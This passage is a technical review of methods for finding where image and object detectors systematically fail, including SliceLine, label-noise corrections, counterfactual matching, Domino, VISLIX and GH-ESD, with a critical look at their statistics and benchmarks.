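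Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets*, had already tried this on celebrity portraits and on pedestrians. CLIP judged gender and age well in the portraits but did worse on pedestrians in street scenes, who may be badly lit, half hidden or in unusual poses. The check on real pedestrians used only 60 cut-outs from Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, and 63 from RailSem19, a set of images taken from trains and trams.

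In the 2025 study, the group left out pedestrians who take up few pixels, because neither CLIP nor a person can reliably judge the age of someone 20 pixels tall, and because size affects detection so strongly that it would dominate the search. This is reasonable for finding less obvious weaknesses, but the remaining pedestrians are easier to detect, and the error rates apply only to them.

A person then checked 60 randomly chosen cut-outs for each attribute value to estimate the label's precision, the share of labels that are correct. In BDD100k, precision ranged from 99% for white skin to 48% for "not blurry".

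### How SliceLine ranks slices

SliceLine ranks the slices. As Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021) explain in *SliceLine*, it gives each slice $S$ the score

$$\text{score}(S) = \alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e} - 1\right) - (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|} - 1\right),$$

where $\bar e_S$ is the error rate in the slice, $\bar e$ is the overall error rate, and the slice contains $|S|$ of the $n$ examples. The first term rewards a high error rate and the second penalises a small slice. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them and has nothing to do with a significance level. The full dataset always scores zero, and SliceLine reports only slices with positive scores.

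Gannamaneni and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.95. A slice with 10% of the data then scores above zero if its error rate is at least 1.5 times the average. A slice with 5% needs more than twice the average, and one with 1% needs more than six times. The tripled miss rate in the low-sun example would give a positive score only if low sun covered more than 2.6% of the objects, so 40 low-sun objects would be too few in any test set of more than 1,560 objects. The score is therefore poorly suited to rare conditions unless the failures are extreme.

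With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a slice with twice the error rate and half the size of another has twice the score, because $\bar e_S/\bar e$ and $n/|S|$ both double. Sagadeeva and Boehm say the two slices have the same score, but this is true only if the score is zero.

The ranking doesn't use a significance test. Sagadeeva and Boehm dropped Slice Finder's t-test and its control of false discoveries. They instead require each slice to contain at least 32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. They argue that large slices, a short list of results and manual inspection make false discoveries unlikely. The size penalty screens out many chance results, but it can't replace a test. In a dataset of 500 objects with a 5% miss rate, a slice of 32 objects whose true miss rate is also 5% has a 21% chance of three or more misses, which is enough for a positive score.

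The 2025 study keeps the 1% minimum size and also requires a slice's error rate to be at least 1.5 times the average. For the railway model, which has a very high error rate overall, the slice's error rate only has to be above average.

### Correcting the error rate for wrong labels

Suppose CLIP labels some pedestrians as wearing dark clothing. Let $p$ be the share of these pedestrians who actually wear it, and $q$ the share of the other pedestrians who don't. The detector's observed error rate is $e_1$ in the first group and $e_0$ in the second. The analyst wants to know the true error rates, $t_1$ for people in dark clothing and $t_0$ for everyone else.

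The correction assumes that, among people in dark clothing, the detector fails equally often whether or not CLIP labelled them correctly, and that the same holds for everyone else. Each observed rate is then a mixture of the two true rates:

$$e_1 = p\,t_1 + (1-p)\,t_0, \qquad e_0 = (1-q)\,t_1 + q\,t_0.$$

Multiplying the first equation by $q$ and the second by $1-p$, then subtracting, eliminates $t_0$ and gives

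$$t_1 = \frac{q\,e_1 - (1-p)\,e_0}{p+q-1}.$$

If 70% of those labelled as wearing dark clothing do, 90% of the rest do not, and the observed error rates are 20% and 10%, the true rate for dark clothing is

$$t_1 = \frac{0.9 \times 0.20 - 0.3 \times 0.10}{0.7 + 0.9 - 1} = \frac{0.15}{0.6} = 25\%.$$

The true rate for everyone else is 8.3%. Wrong labels had mixed the two groups and reduced the gap between them from 16.7 percentage points to 10. In general, the correction divides the observed gap by $p+q-1$. If this denominator is near zero, the labels contain almost no information about clothing, and the method discards the slice as invalid.

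For two attributes together, the method multiplies their precisions, which assumes that CLIP's mistakes on one are unrelated to its mistakes on the other. The group compares three variants:

- SWD-1 (for "systematic weakness detector") runs SliceLine on the observed error rates.
- SWD-2 runs it on the corrected rates.
- SWD-3 merges the two lists, sorts them by score, and removes duplicates and invalid slices.

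By the same algebra, the true rates are equal exactly when the observed rates are equal, as long as the assumption holds and the denominator isn't zero. Wrong labels therefore won't create a difference where none exists. An analyst can run an ordinary significance test on the labelled groups and needs the correction only to estimate the effect size. But wrong labels reduce the test's power. With a denominator of 0.6 and groups of similar size, detecting the same true gap takes roughly 2.8 times as much data as with perfect labels.

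### When the labeller and the detector fail together

The independence assumption is doubtful for images, because darkness, blur and occlusion make a pedestrian harder both to describe and to detect. Gannamaneni and colleagues report that the assumption doesn't always hold in their experiments. Their full formula has terms for this dependence, but they omit those terms in practice because estimating them for every combination would take much more checking by hand.

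The omission can reverse a conclusion. In a hypothetical set of 5,000 pedestrians with the precisions and observed error rates of the worked example, CLIP labels 1,000 as wearing dark clothing, 700 correctly and 300 wrongly. It misses dark clothing on 400 of the other 4,000. The table shows three ways the detector could produce the same observed error rates of 20% and 10%.

| Where the detector fails most | Misses among the 700 | Among the 300 | Among the 400 | Among the other 3,600 | True rate, dark clothing | True rate, other clothing |
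|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On dark clothing, however labelled | 175 | 25 | 100 | 300 | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| On people wrongly labelled as wearing dark clothing | 70 | 130 | 40 | 360 | 10.0% | 12.6% |
| On dark clothing, especially where CLIP overlooks it | 185 | 15 | 220 | 180 | 36.8% | 5.0% |

The simplified correction gives 25% in every row. In the middle row, the 300 pedestrians might be wearing light clothes in shadow, where CLIP mistakes the clothes for dark ones and the detector misses 43% of the people. In that case, dark clothing does not raise the miss rate, and more training images of it would not solve the problem. A significance test on the labelled groups would also raise a false alarm. Comparing the detector's error rates on correctly and wrongly labelled pedestrians could reveal this dependence between labelling errors and detector errors, but 60 checked images per attribute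 value contain few errors of either kind.

### Tests with known answers

The group first tested the method on 200,000 rows of simulated data with nine yes-or-no attributes and planted weaknesses. About 30 of the 162 possible slices defined by one or two attributes were weak. They simulated good, medium and bad labels 100 times each and compared the results with a search that used the true attributes.

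With good labels, all three variants found nearly the same slices as that search. SWD-1 missed many weak slices when the labels were medium or bad. SWD-3 found many more than SWD-1 and slightly more than SWD-2, but it also reported some false ones. The corrected error rates were either close to the true rates or too high, and the group considers overestimates safer than underestimates.

This simulation favoured the correction because it added labelling errors at random, regardless of where the detector failed. The bad labels were also unusual, with accuracies of 10% to 40% for one value of an attribute and 30% to 60% for the other, so the two never summed to more than 100%. Such labels tend to be negatively correlated with the true values, and a formula that accounts for this can reverse them. Purely random labels would be a harder test.

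A more realistic test used CelebA, which contains 202,599 celebrity photos with existing attribute labels. A general image classifier had to recognise that each photo showed a person, and did so 94.4% of the time. The top seven slices from SWD-3 all involved hats, because the model often classified a person in a hat as an "artifact". The table compares the error rates with those computed from the dataset's own labels.

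| People wearing hats who are also | Observed error | Corrected error | Error with the dataset's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| Female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| Without glasses | 33% | 54% | 45% |
| Without a goatee | 33% | 53% | 46% |
| Not bald | 32% | 51% | 44% |

The correction reduced the average deviation from 16 percentage points to 10, but it overshot in six of the seven slices. It hardly changed which slices the search found, since the same seven ranked second to eighth in SWD-1. The top slice in SWD-1 was people with hats and pale skin. CLIP labels pale skin badly, and SWD-3 discarded that slice as invalid, which is perhaps the correction's clearest benefit in this experiment.

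All seven slices describe the same weakness. Slice Finder would have reported the hat slice once and not subdivided it further. SliceLine has no rule against subdividing a reported slice, so near-duplicates can fill a short list.

Gannamaneni and colleagues also ran three methods, Spotlight, DOMINO and SVM FD, that group similar images without a list of attributes. Spotlight's top group had an error rate of 92% but no description. DOMINO's top group contained 64% of all the model's errors and came with descriptions such as "a photo of the vocalist person". SVM FD correctly described its group as people wearing hats. These methods could find a weakness that nobody had listed, but only if someone can work out what the images have in common.

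### Weak slices in driving and railway images

The group then tested three models on pedestrians: an object detector (Faster R-CNN) on BDD100k, and two models that mark the pixels belonging to each object, SETR on Cityscapes and Panoptic-FCN on RailSem19. The table shows corrected error rates, and "sharp" means not blurry.

| Dataset | Average error | Top five slices from SWD-3 |
|---|---|---|
| BDD100k | 5.7% | Sharp and occluded (22%); sharp with dark clothing (21%); sharp and adult (15%); sharp (13%); sharp and male (13%) |
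| Cityscapes | 1.5% | Dark skin and adult (10%); dark skin with dark clothing (9%); dark skin and female (9%); dark skin and sharp (8%); dark skin (6%) |
| RailSem19 | 64.4% | Young (87%); young and not a construction worker (87%); dark skin with dark clothing (88%); young and sharp (91%); young with dark skin (100%) |

The BDD100k result is strange because one would expect a detector to do better on sharp images. All five slices depend on the label "not blurry", which has a precision of only 48%. The precision for "blurry" is 71%, so the denominator is only 0.19, and the correction magnifies the observed gap more than fivefold. Each precision comes from 60 images and has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the denominator could easily be 0.10 or 0.28. The correction would magnify the gap tenfold at 0.10 and less than fourfold at 0.28.

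The error rates for pedestrians labelled sharp and blurry, inferred from the published figures, differed by only about two percentage points. With about 130 errors among about 2,240 pedestrians, the standard error of that difference is about one point. The listed attributes form 202 slices of one or two attributes, and chance alone would produce several differences of this size among them. The BDD100k ranking is therefore weak evidence that sharpness matters.

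The other datasets show a similar pattern. The next table gives the denominator, $p+q-1$, for each attribute that CLIP labelled. A value of 1 means perfect labels.

| Attribute | BDD100k | Cityscapes | RailSem19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Gender | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Clothing colour | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Skin colour | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Blur | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
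| Construction worker | not labelled | not labelled | 0.62 |

In every dataset, the attribute that dominates the top five has the lowest denominator or ties for the lowest. This pattern may be partly real, if pedestrians who are hard to label are also hard to detect. But ranking by corrected rates would favour badly labelled attributes even without such a link, because the correction magnifies their chance fluctuations most.

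The 100% error rate for young pedestrians with dark skin in RailSem19 illustrates the danger. By the method's own approximation, only about 24% of pedestrians with both labels really have both attributes. The reported gap of 46 points to the average implies that the formula gave an error rate of 110%, which was then capped at 100%.

In Cityscapes, 45% of the "dark skin" labels are wrong. If many of the mislabelled pedestrians are in shadow, poor light rather than skin colour could explain why the detector misses them. The finding is still worth following up, because missing dark-skinned pedestrians more often would be a serious defect. Labelling skin colour by hand and comparing miss rates for pedestrians in similar light would test this directly.

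### Whether the named attribute is to blame

Even with perfect labels, an attribute can coincide with the real cause of the errors. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila, 2023) tested for this with 24,424 pedestrians from CARLA, a driving simulator that records each pedestrian's properties exactly. The study tested DeepLabv3+, a model that marks the pixels belonging to each object. It scored the model on each pedestrian by intersection over union and excluded pedestrians the model missed completely.

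The simulator builds its pedestrians from a set of numbered digital figures. The model did worst on figures 9 and 23 and best on figures 4, 8, 24 and 26. To find out whether the figure itself was responsible, the study compared pedestrians in similar circumstances:

1. Take each pedestrian in the smaller of two groups, such as figure 9 and figure 4.
2. Find the pedestrian in the other group who is most similar in distance, visible share, pixel count, box size and horizontal position.
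3. Discard the pair if the two are still too different.
4. Average the difference in score over the remaining pairs.

| Strong figure | Gap to figure 9, all pedestrians | Gap to figure 9, matched | Gap to figure 23, all pedestrians | Gap to figure 23, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

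Matching nearly removes the gap for figure 9, so this figure scored badly mainly because it tended to appear in difficult circumstances. More training images of it would probably help little. The gap for figure 23 grows after matching, so the figure itself is probably the problem. It also had only half as many training examples as figure 26.

The pairs also help locate the real cause. Pedestrians with figure 4 who served as matches for figure 9 scored 0.41 on average, while the other pedestrians with figure 4 averaged 0.60, so an engineer could look for what the matched pedestrians have in common.

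Adee's adjustment for traffic density does the same for a single confounder. Matching handles several at once, but it can only account for recorded attributes. In real images, CLIP's mistakes would also make the matches worse. Gannamaneni and colleagues report no significance test for the matched gaps. A randomisation test could check these gaps by swapping the two members of randomly chosen pairs. One pedestrian can be the match for several others, so pairs that share a pedestrian would have to be swapped together.

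This kind of matching would suit the Cityscapes result on skin colour, with image brightness as one of the matched attributes. The 2025 study mentions it only as a possible next step.

### Choosing which frames to examine

Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC) uses predefined conditions to decide which recordings engineers should examine first. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, Hüger (2026) of the automotive software company CARIAD had OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5 Thinking propose risky conditions for pedestrian detection in German cities. He then reduced the list to six that simple signals can approximate. He excluded people at pedestrian crossings because no available signal identified this condition reliably.

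Each slice has a weight that reflects how severe a miss would be, how often the condition occurs, how hard detection is, and how likely people are to trust the system too much. A frame's risk score is the sum of the weights of the slices it belongs to. Hüger scored 1,000 frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset and selected the 200 with the highest scores.

| Slice | Signal | Weight | Share of all 1,000 frames | Share of the 200 selected |
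|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian near or behind a vehicle | Detected person and vehicle boxes close together or overlapping | 0.23 | 12.2% | 61.0% |
| Night or low light | Low average brightness, many dark pixels | 0.19 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Small or distant pedestrian | Small detected person box | 0.15 | 24.9% | 83.0% |
| Glare | Many bright pixels, high contrast | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Crowd | Number of detected people | 0.08 | 2.6% | 12.5% |
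| Motion blur | Low sharpness | 0.05 | 10.0% | 10.5% |

In the main result, 34.0% of 200 random frames belonged to a risk slice and contained at least one missed pedestrian, compared with 35.0% of frames chosen by a simple set of rules and 98.5% of the frames with the highest risk scores.

This difference is weak evidence of how well RISC finds failures, because the measure counts only frames inside a risk slice. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 are in no slice, so random selection could reach only about 37% on average even if every frame contained a miss. RISC selected all of its 200 frames from the other 366. Roughly 93% of the randomly selected frames that belong to a slice must have contained a miss, so a fairer comparison is about 93% for random selection against 98.5% for RISC.

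The detector, YOLOv8n, was also very weak. It is the smallest model in the YOLOv8 family and ran on reduced images, and it missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random frames. At that rate, almost any frame with several pedestrians contains a miss. The miss rate in the selected frames was lower, at 87.3%.

The rate is lower partly because the slices for vehicles, small pedestrians and crowds depend on the output of the detector being tested. If the detector misses everyone in a frame, the frame gets none of these labels and drops down the ranking, although it may be the one an engineer most needs to see. Hüger acknowledges this link and describes the results as measuring how productive the selection is, not how robust the detector is. The labels could instead come from a separate detector, or from human annotations where they exist.

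Brightness, glare and blur don't have this problem, since they come from the image alone. Only blur has enough frames for a comparison, because its threshold always marks the least sharp 10% of frames as blurred, however sharp the recordings are. The miss rate was 87.6% in the selected frames that were blurred, practically the same as in the whole selection. All 100 blurred frames in the original 1,000 would give a better test, since RISC mostly selected its frames for other reasons.

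RISC also requires engineers to report which slices have too little data to support a conclusion, although it sets no minimum number of frames. In this experiment, the requirement applies to night, which has two frames in the entire set, and glare, which has three. None of the glare frames was selected, because glare alone scores less than a single small pedestrian. Hüger suggests reserving places in the selection for each slice and adding random frames as a control. The random frames would also let engineers estimate the ordinary miss rate, which any significance test on a slice needs for comparison.

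## Describing an object detector's failures in words

A sentence can describe cases like "a bicycle half hidden by its rider" or "a dumpster that looks like a truck", which a fixed list of attributes such as age, clothing and blur can't express. One way to find such a sentence is to group the images on which the detector failed and name what each group has in common. Another is to write the sentence first, find the objects that fit it, and check how often the detector fails on them.

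A group assembled from failures has a high error rate whatever it is named, so that rate doesn't show whether the detector does badly on everything the name describes. A description written before anyone has looked at the errors avoids this bias, but it covers only the conditions its author thought of.

### Grouping failures that look alike

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) groups images using their CLIP embeddings, which are numerical codes. It fits a mixture model, which treats the dataset as overlapping clusters, each with a typical embedding, true label and prediction. Images in the same cluster therefore tend to look alike and to produce the same kind of error. Domino reports the clusters with the largest gap between labels and predictions, and describes each with a phrase whose CLIP embedding is close to the cluster's.

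Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with a known weak slice, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified the slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced its exact name in 35%.

Domino works on whole images, but a detector may find one car in an image and miss another. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore computes an embedding for each detection or missed object. It embeds a crop of the object's box and a crop of a region twice that size, then joins the two embeddings to include the surroundings. In one example, a car detector mistook three barrels for a car, and the wider crop shows that they were in a motorcycle's sidecar. A clustering program then finds dense groups of misses and false detections, leaving out isolated ones. A vision-language model describes each failure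 in text, and a language model condenses the descriptions into an explanation of the group.

Six machine-learning practitioners who work on driver assistance and automated driving tried VISLIX on detectors for cars, people, chairs and dogs. They generally liked it, but two found some explanations superficial. One explanation was that the detector mistook towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues think it more likely that the detector found only part of the dog or that the towels and pillows hid it. The language model received only descriptions of failures, so it couldn't check whether towels and pillows were equally common around dogs the detector found.

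### The error rate of a group built from errors

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, describe how grouping images can mislead. Suppose a model is right on 90% of images of zebras with people, and a method returns only the other 10% as a group. "Zebras with people" describes every image in the group, and the model is wrong on all of them. Someone who sees only this group might conclude that the model fails on all images of zebras with people.

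VISLIX reduces this problem by adding correct detections to a group of failures after forming it. It adds a correct detection if that detection is closer to the nearest failure in the group than neighbouring failures are to each other on average. The group's precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects that the detector found) therefore depend on this rule. A tightly packed group gains few correct detections, so it tends to score worse than a loose one.

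In the trial, one practitioner suspected that snow impaired the car detector. He searched for cars in snowy weather and adjusted the similarity threshold until he had a group with five false detections and eight misses. VISLIX reported a precision of 38% and a recall of 27% for the group, which implies three correct detections. Recall was 78% for all cars in the validation images. If each of the 11 real cars in the group had the usual 22% chance of being missed, eight or more misses would occur in about one in 2,300 such groups.

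That calculation would be valid if the 11 cars were all the cars in snow, or a random sample of them. But the search covers only explanations, which VISLIX writes only for failures, so a car that the detector found in snow could be among the 11 only if it was close to a failure. If the images contained another 29 cars in snow that the detector found, recall in snow would be 32 out of 40, or 80%, slightly better than average. To test the suspicion, someone would have to label every car in snow, whether or not the detector found it.

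### Planting failures and counting discoveries

Nobody knows all of a model's weaknesses on ordinary data, so it is impossible to count how many a method misses. Plumb and colleagues therefore built SpotCheck, which creates models with known weaknesses. It generates simple images of coloured shapes and trains a model to detect whether an image contains a square. To create a weakness, it mislabels every training image that has a certain combination of features, such as a square and a circle. The model learns the wrong answer for that combination, so it fails on the matching test images, which keep their correct labels.

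Let $G$ be a group that a method returns and $B$ the set of images with a planted failure. The group belongs to that failure if the share

$$\frac{|G \cap B|}{|G|}$$

is above a chosen threshold. The method has discovered the failure if the groups that belong to it jointly contain enough of its images. The discovery rate is the share of planted failures that the method discovers, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to no planted failure. This is the actual share in one experiment, whereas Benjamini and Hochberg's rate is an expected value.

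Plumb and colleagues generated a benchmark of 100 combinations of dataset and model, each with one to three planted failures. Their method, PlaneSpot, compresses the tested model's internal representation of each image to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence, and clusters the result. PlaneSpot had a discovery rate of 0.88 and a false discovery rate of 0.02. According to *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), which reuses the benchmark, Plumb and colleagues found that existing methods performed poorly when a model had several planted failures.

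The low false discovery rate is weak evidence of how the methods would perform on real detectors. The models in SpotCheck were correct about 99% of the time outside the planted failures and almost never inside them. A method therefore had hardly any chance errors that it could mistake for a group, and the difference it had to detect was close to 100 percentage points, compared with 10 in the low-sun example. Plumb and colleagues also computed the rate without the combinations in which a method discovered nothing.

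Xu, Dhanani and colleagues (2025), in *VCR*, planted failures in a real detector's output and left its ordinary errors elsewhere unchanged. They defined slices by the colour, size, shape or surroundings of the objects, then shifted the predicted boxes in each slice until they typically overlapped the real ones by only about 0.4. They compared Domino with their own method, which cuts images into segments such as poles and wheels, then searches combinations of segments and box properties. In 1,713 settings, their method usually matched the planted slice better. Its lead was largest for slices defined by box size or shape, which their method records as attributes and Domino does not.

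Xu and colleagues scored each method on the best of its top 10 slices, so a method could return nine false slices without lowering its score. They warn that segments can coincide with errors without causing them and that an expert has to check each pattern.

### How often people name a group correctly

Correctly grouping a model's failures is of little use if people then describe the group wrongly. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens among 15 computer-science students with some experience in machine learning or computer vision. The study calls the task object detection, but the model, a ResNet-18, only labelled the objects in an image and didn't locate them with boxes. It made an error when it missed an object, such as a giraffe, that was in the image.

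For each of five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), Johnson and colleagues took the top four groups from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot, and four groups of randomly chosen errors for comparison, making 60 groups in all. Each student saw 12 groups, up to 20 images at a time, without knowing where they came from. For each group, the student described where the model seemed to do badly, marked the images that fitted the description, and rated how hard the group was to describe. Three students described each group, for a total of 180 descriptions.

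The researchers then tested each description on a wider sample of images:

1. CLIP ranked all test images of that kind of object by how well they fitted the description.
2. The researchers looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that really fitted.
3. They compared the model's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on the 100 images that best fitted a plain caption such as "a photo of broccoli".
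4. They counted the description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower on the images that fitted it.

They found at least 15 images that fit the description for 136 of the 180 descriptions and left out the other 44. Because the result might depend on how CLIP retrieved the images, they repeated the test in two other ways, shown in the table's third and fourth columns. The third column compares the same fitting images with all images of that kind of object. The fourth makes the same comparison but ranks images by how much better they fit the description than the plain caption.

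| Source of the group | Correct, main test | Correct, compared with all images | Correct, contrastive ranking | Images that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% | 8.8 |
| All descriptions | 51% | 37% | 68% | not reported |

Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant in all three tests, while PlaneSpot's was not significant in any. The analysis treats the 136 descriptions as independent, although sets of three describe the same images. With only 20 independent results per method, Domino's lead of 38 points in the main test would still be about 2.6 standard errors, while PlaneSpot's lead of 14 points would be less than one. Domino may have had an advantage because CLIP formed its groups and also retrieved the test images, whereas PlaneSpot used the tested model's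 own representation.

People's absolute accuracy is much less certain, ranging from 37% to 68% overall depending on the test. CLIP tends to retrieve clear, typical views. The model recognised broccoli in 88% of the images CLIP ranked highest for the plain caption, but in only 58% of all broccoli images.

Even random errors led to a correct description about a third of the time, so the expert review of lidar scenes at Bosch also needed a comparison group.

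Descriptions that fitted more of the images in their group were no more likely to be correct. For Domino and PlaneSpot, the correlation between the number of images a description fitted and whether it was correct was 0.06 (p = 0.60). Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions. The zebra example would lead us to expect this, because every image in a group can show zebras with people without the group being a representative sample of such images.

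The students also disagreed about what they saw. Their three descriptions all differed for 12 of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and were equivalent for 10, including one they all described as broccoli on pizza. An engineer who relies on one person's description may therefore test only one of several plausible explanations.

### Writing the conditions first

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a since-revised study from Apple, reverses the order. Like SMART, it has a language model propose conditions, but as sentences about images instead of rules for the columns of a table.

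Some of the sentences come from the general knowledge of the language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It receives a short description of the task and lists situations in which a detector might miss an object, mistake something else for it, or assign it to the wrong class. For bicycles, it might list "bicycle at night" or "bicycle lying on the ground".

Other sentences come from the images. A vision-language model captions marked regions in a sample of images, guided by attributes that a language model suggested. The language model then collects values that recur in the captions, such as "by person" and "by car" for the attribute occlusion, and turns them into sentences.

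A vision-language model called Qwen2.5-VL-7B then judges how well each object fits each sentence. It receives the image, the coordinates of the object's box and the sentence, and has to answer yes or no. Internally, the model gives each possible answer a raw score, $z_{\text{yes}}$ or $z_{\text{no}}$. The matching score of the object is

$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}},$$

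which always lies between 0 and 1. Raw scores of 2 for yes and 0 for no give a matching score of 0.88. Zhang and colleagues also tried asking for a number directly and offering "not sure" as a third answer, but both worked much worse.

The objects include correct detections, missed objects and false detections, so the method can compare failures with successes from the start.

### Testing for a rising error rate

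GH-ESD tests whether errors become more frequent as objects fit the sentence better, rather than comparing the error rate of objects that fit with the rate for other objects. Zhang and colleagues argue that error rates vary too much between conditions for any fixed cutoff to work, and that a wrong match by the vision-language model can create a spurious group.

The method keeps only objects with a matching score above 0.5 and sorts them by score. It then slides a window along the sorted list and fits a straight line in each window. If $\ell_i$ is the error of object $i$ (for example, 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection), the slope in window $w$ is

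$$\text{slope}_w = \frac{\sum_{i \in w}(c_i - \bar c)(\ell_i - \bar \ell)}{\sum_{i \in w}(c_i - \bar c)^2},$$

where $\bar c$ and $\bar\ell$ are the averages in the window. The method takes the largest slope over all windows and accepts the condition if that slope is above 0.2. It discards windows with too few objects, with fewer than five given as an example.

This trend test works best for conditions that come in degrees. For example, a detector should mistake a dumpster for a truck more often as the dumpster looks more like one. For a condition such as an open suitcase, however, the matching score mainly reflects the vision-language model's confidence. If a detector misses 60% of open suitcases regardless of that score, the true slope is zero, so the test has no trend to detect even though the weakness is severe.

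A slope of 0.2 is also a small effect. It means the error rate rises by 10 percentage points over the whole range of scores, from 0.5 to 1. Within a narrow window of scores, chance easily produces a much steeper slope.

Suppose 40 objects fit a harmless condition, their scores are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and the detector has a 5% chance of missing each one. In a window of five objects, a single missed object that scores just above four detected ones gives a slope of about 16, or 80 times the threshold. The probability that at least one window passes is about 85%. Even if one window covers all 40 objects, with no search for the steepest part, the probability is about 18%. Zhang and colleagues don't give the test's false-alarm rate, which would depend on the window size and the number of objects.

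The windows in the experiments were probably often much larger than five, since the maximum reported slope for faces partly hidden by objects is 1.32, far below what the smallest windows would produce. But the benchmark has 1,672 partly hidden faces and only 12 open suitcases, too few to fill a large window.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a version based on Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how consistently errors increase with the matching score, on a scale from −1 to 1. It accepts a condition if the correlation is at least 0.5 and the p-value is below 0.05. This removes the most extreme false alarms. When each outcome is either a hit or a miss, an exact test needs at least seven objects to give a p-value below 0.05, because with fewer there are too few ways to arrange the outcomes.

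The results with this version remained stable after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across conditions. However, the test runs at several window sizes, and the paper doesn't explain how the results are combined. If the test keeps the smallest p-value across window sizes, that value is already too small before the correction.

Randomisation testing would calibrate the maximum, as it does for the subset scan. An analyst could repeatedly shuffle the errors among the objects that fit a condition, finding the steepest window after each shuffle, and then apply the Benjamini-Hochberg rule to the resulting p-values.

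### Results on Apple's benchmark

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues built the Grounded Error Slice Dataset (GESD) from about 12,000 public images, including 3,769 driving scenes from the KITTI dataset. They ran four object detectors on the images and collected all misses and false detections. Three computer-vision researchers studied these errors and defined 21 weak slices, such as partly hidden cars, people inside cars, and trailers mistaken for trucks. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours assigning objects to the slices. The dataset has another 21 slices for models that mark an object's pixels.

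The main comparison is with HiBug2, which has a vision-language model tag each object and then searches for combinations of tags with many errors. Zhang and colleagues also adapted FACTS, which groups images by their embeddings, and HiBug, the predecessor of HiBug2. The measure is Precision@10, which counts, for each true slice, how many of the 10 objects that best fit a proposed slice belong to the true one. The table also gives results for the top 5 and top 20.

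| Objects counted | FACTS | HiBug | HiBug2 with GPT | HiBug2 with Gemini | GH-ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Top 10 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Top 20 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

GH-ESD's scores for individual slices range from 0.2 to 1.0, so its average of 0.73 has a standard error of about 0.05. Its lead of 0.10 over HiBug2 is plausible but not very certain, and the lead nearly disappears for the top five objects when both methods use Gemini. Conditions from general knowledge alone scored 0.62 and those from captions alone scored 0.21, but the two together scored 0.73, so the captions contributed conditions that general knowledge had missed.

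The two methods differ more in the length of their lists. GH-ESD proposed 102 slices, and HiBug2 proposed 3,666 combinations of up to three tags. Of GH-ESD's slices, 74% matched a true slice in meaning, and together they covered 19 of the 21 true slices (90%). Of HiBug2's combinations, 36% matched a true slice, and together they covered 15 (71%). Gemini, which had also written GH-ESD's conditions, judged whether the meanings matched. The true slices were sentences, like GH-ESD's, which probably made them easier to match with its slices than with HiBug2's combinations of tags.

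The shorter list would help any proper significance test. Under Bonferroni's rule, a condition with 40 objects, tested against a usual miss rate of 5%, would need 9 misses to count as significant among 102 conditions, but 11 among 3,666. If the condition's true miss rate were 15%, the test would have a 14% chance of detecting the increase with the short list and a 3% chance with the long one.

Precision@10 measures whether a proposed slice contains the right objects, so a slice with the wrong name can still score well. The best match for missed people inside cars was named "out of focus person", and 9 of its 10 objects were correct. In the pixel-marking part of the benchmark, "airplanes with custom paint jobs" scored 0.9 for a slice in which the marked area extended too far because something partly hid the airplane. A developer who used either name to choose training images would collect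 the wrong ones.

### A benchmark without chance errors

After defining the slices, Zhang and colleagues replaced all predictions outside them with the correct answers. This prevents a method from losing points for finding a real weakness the experts had overlooked, but it also removes the scattered errors that cause false alarms.

The harmless condition discussed earlier has 40 objects and a 5% miss rate. In ordinary output, a detector has an 87% chance of missing at least one of them, and one miss is often enough to produce a steep slope. In the benchmark, there are no misses if none of the objects belongs to a defined slice, so every slope is exactly zero. The test then rejects the condition, no matter how poorly the test would control false alarms elsewhere.

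The replacement may explain one of the paper's examples. Zhang and colleagues give "very distant cars" as a condition that the test filtered out because its errors showed no consistent trend. Distance strongly affects real detectors, as the nuScenes data showed, but distant cars are not among the 21 slices. If the example comes from the cleaned data, misses of distant cars would remain only where the cars also belonged to one of those slices, such as partly hidden cars.

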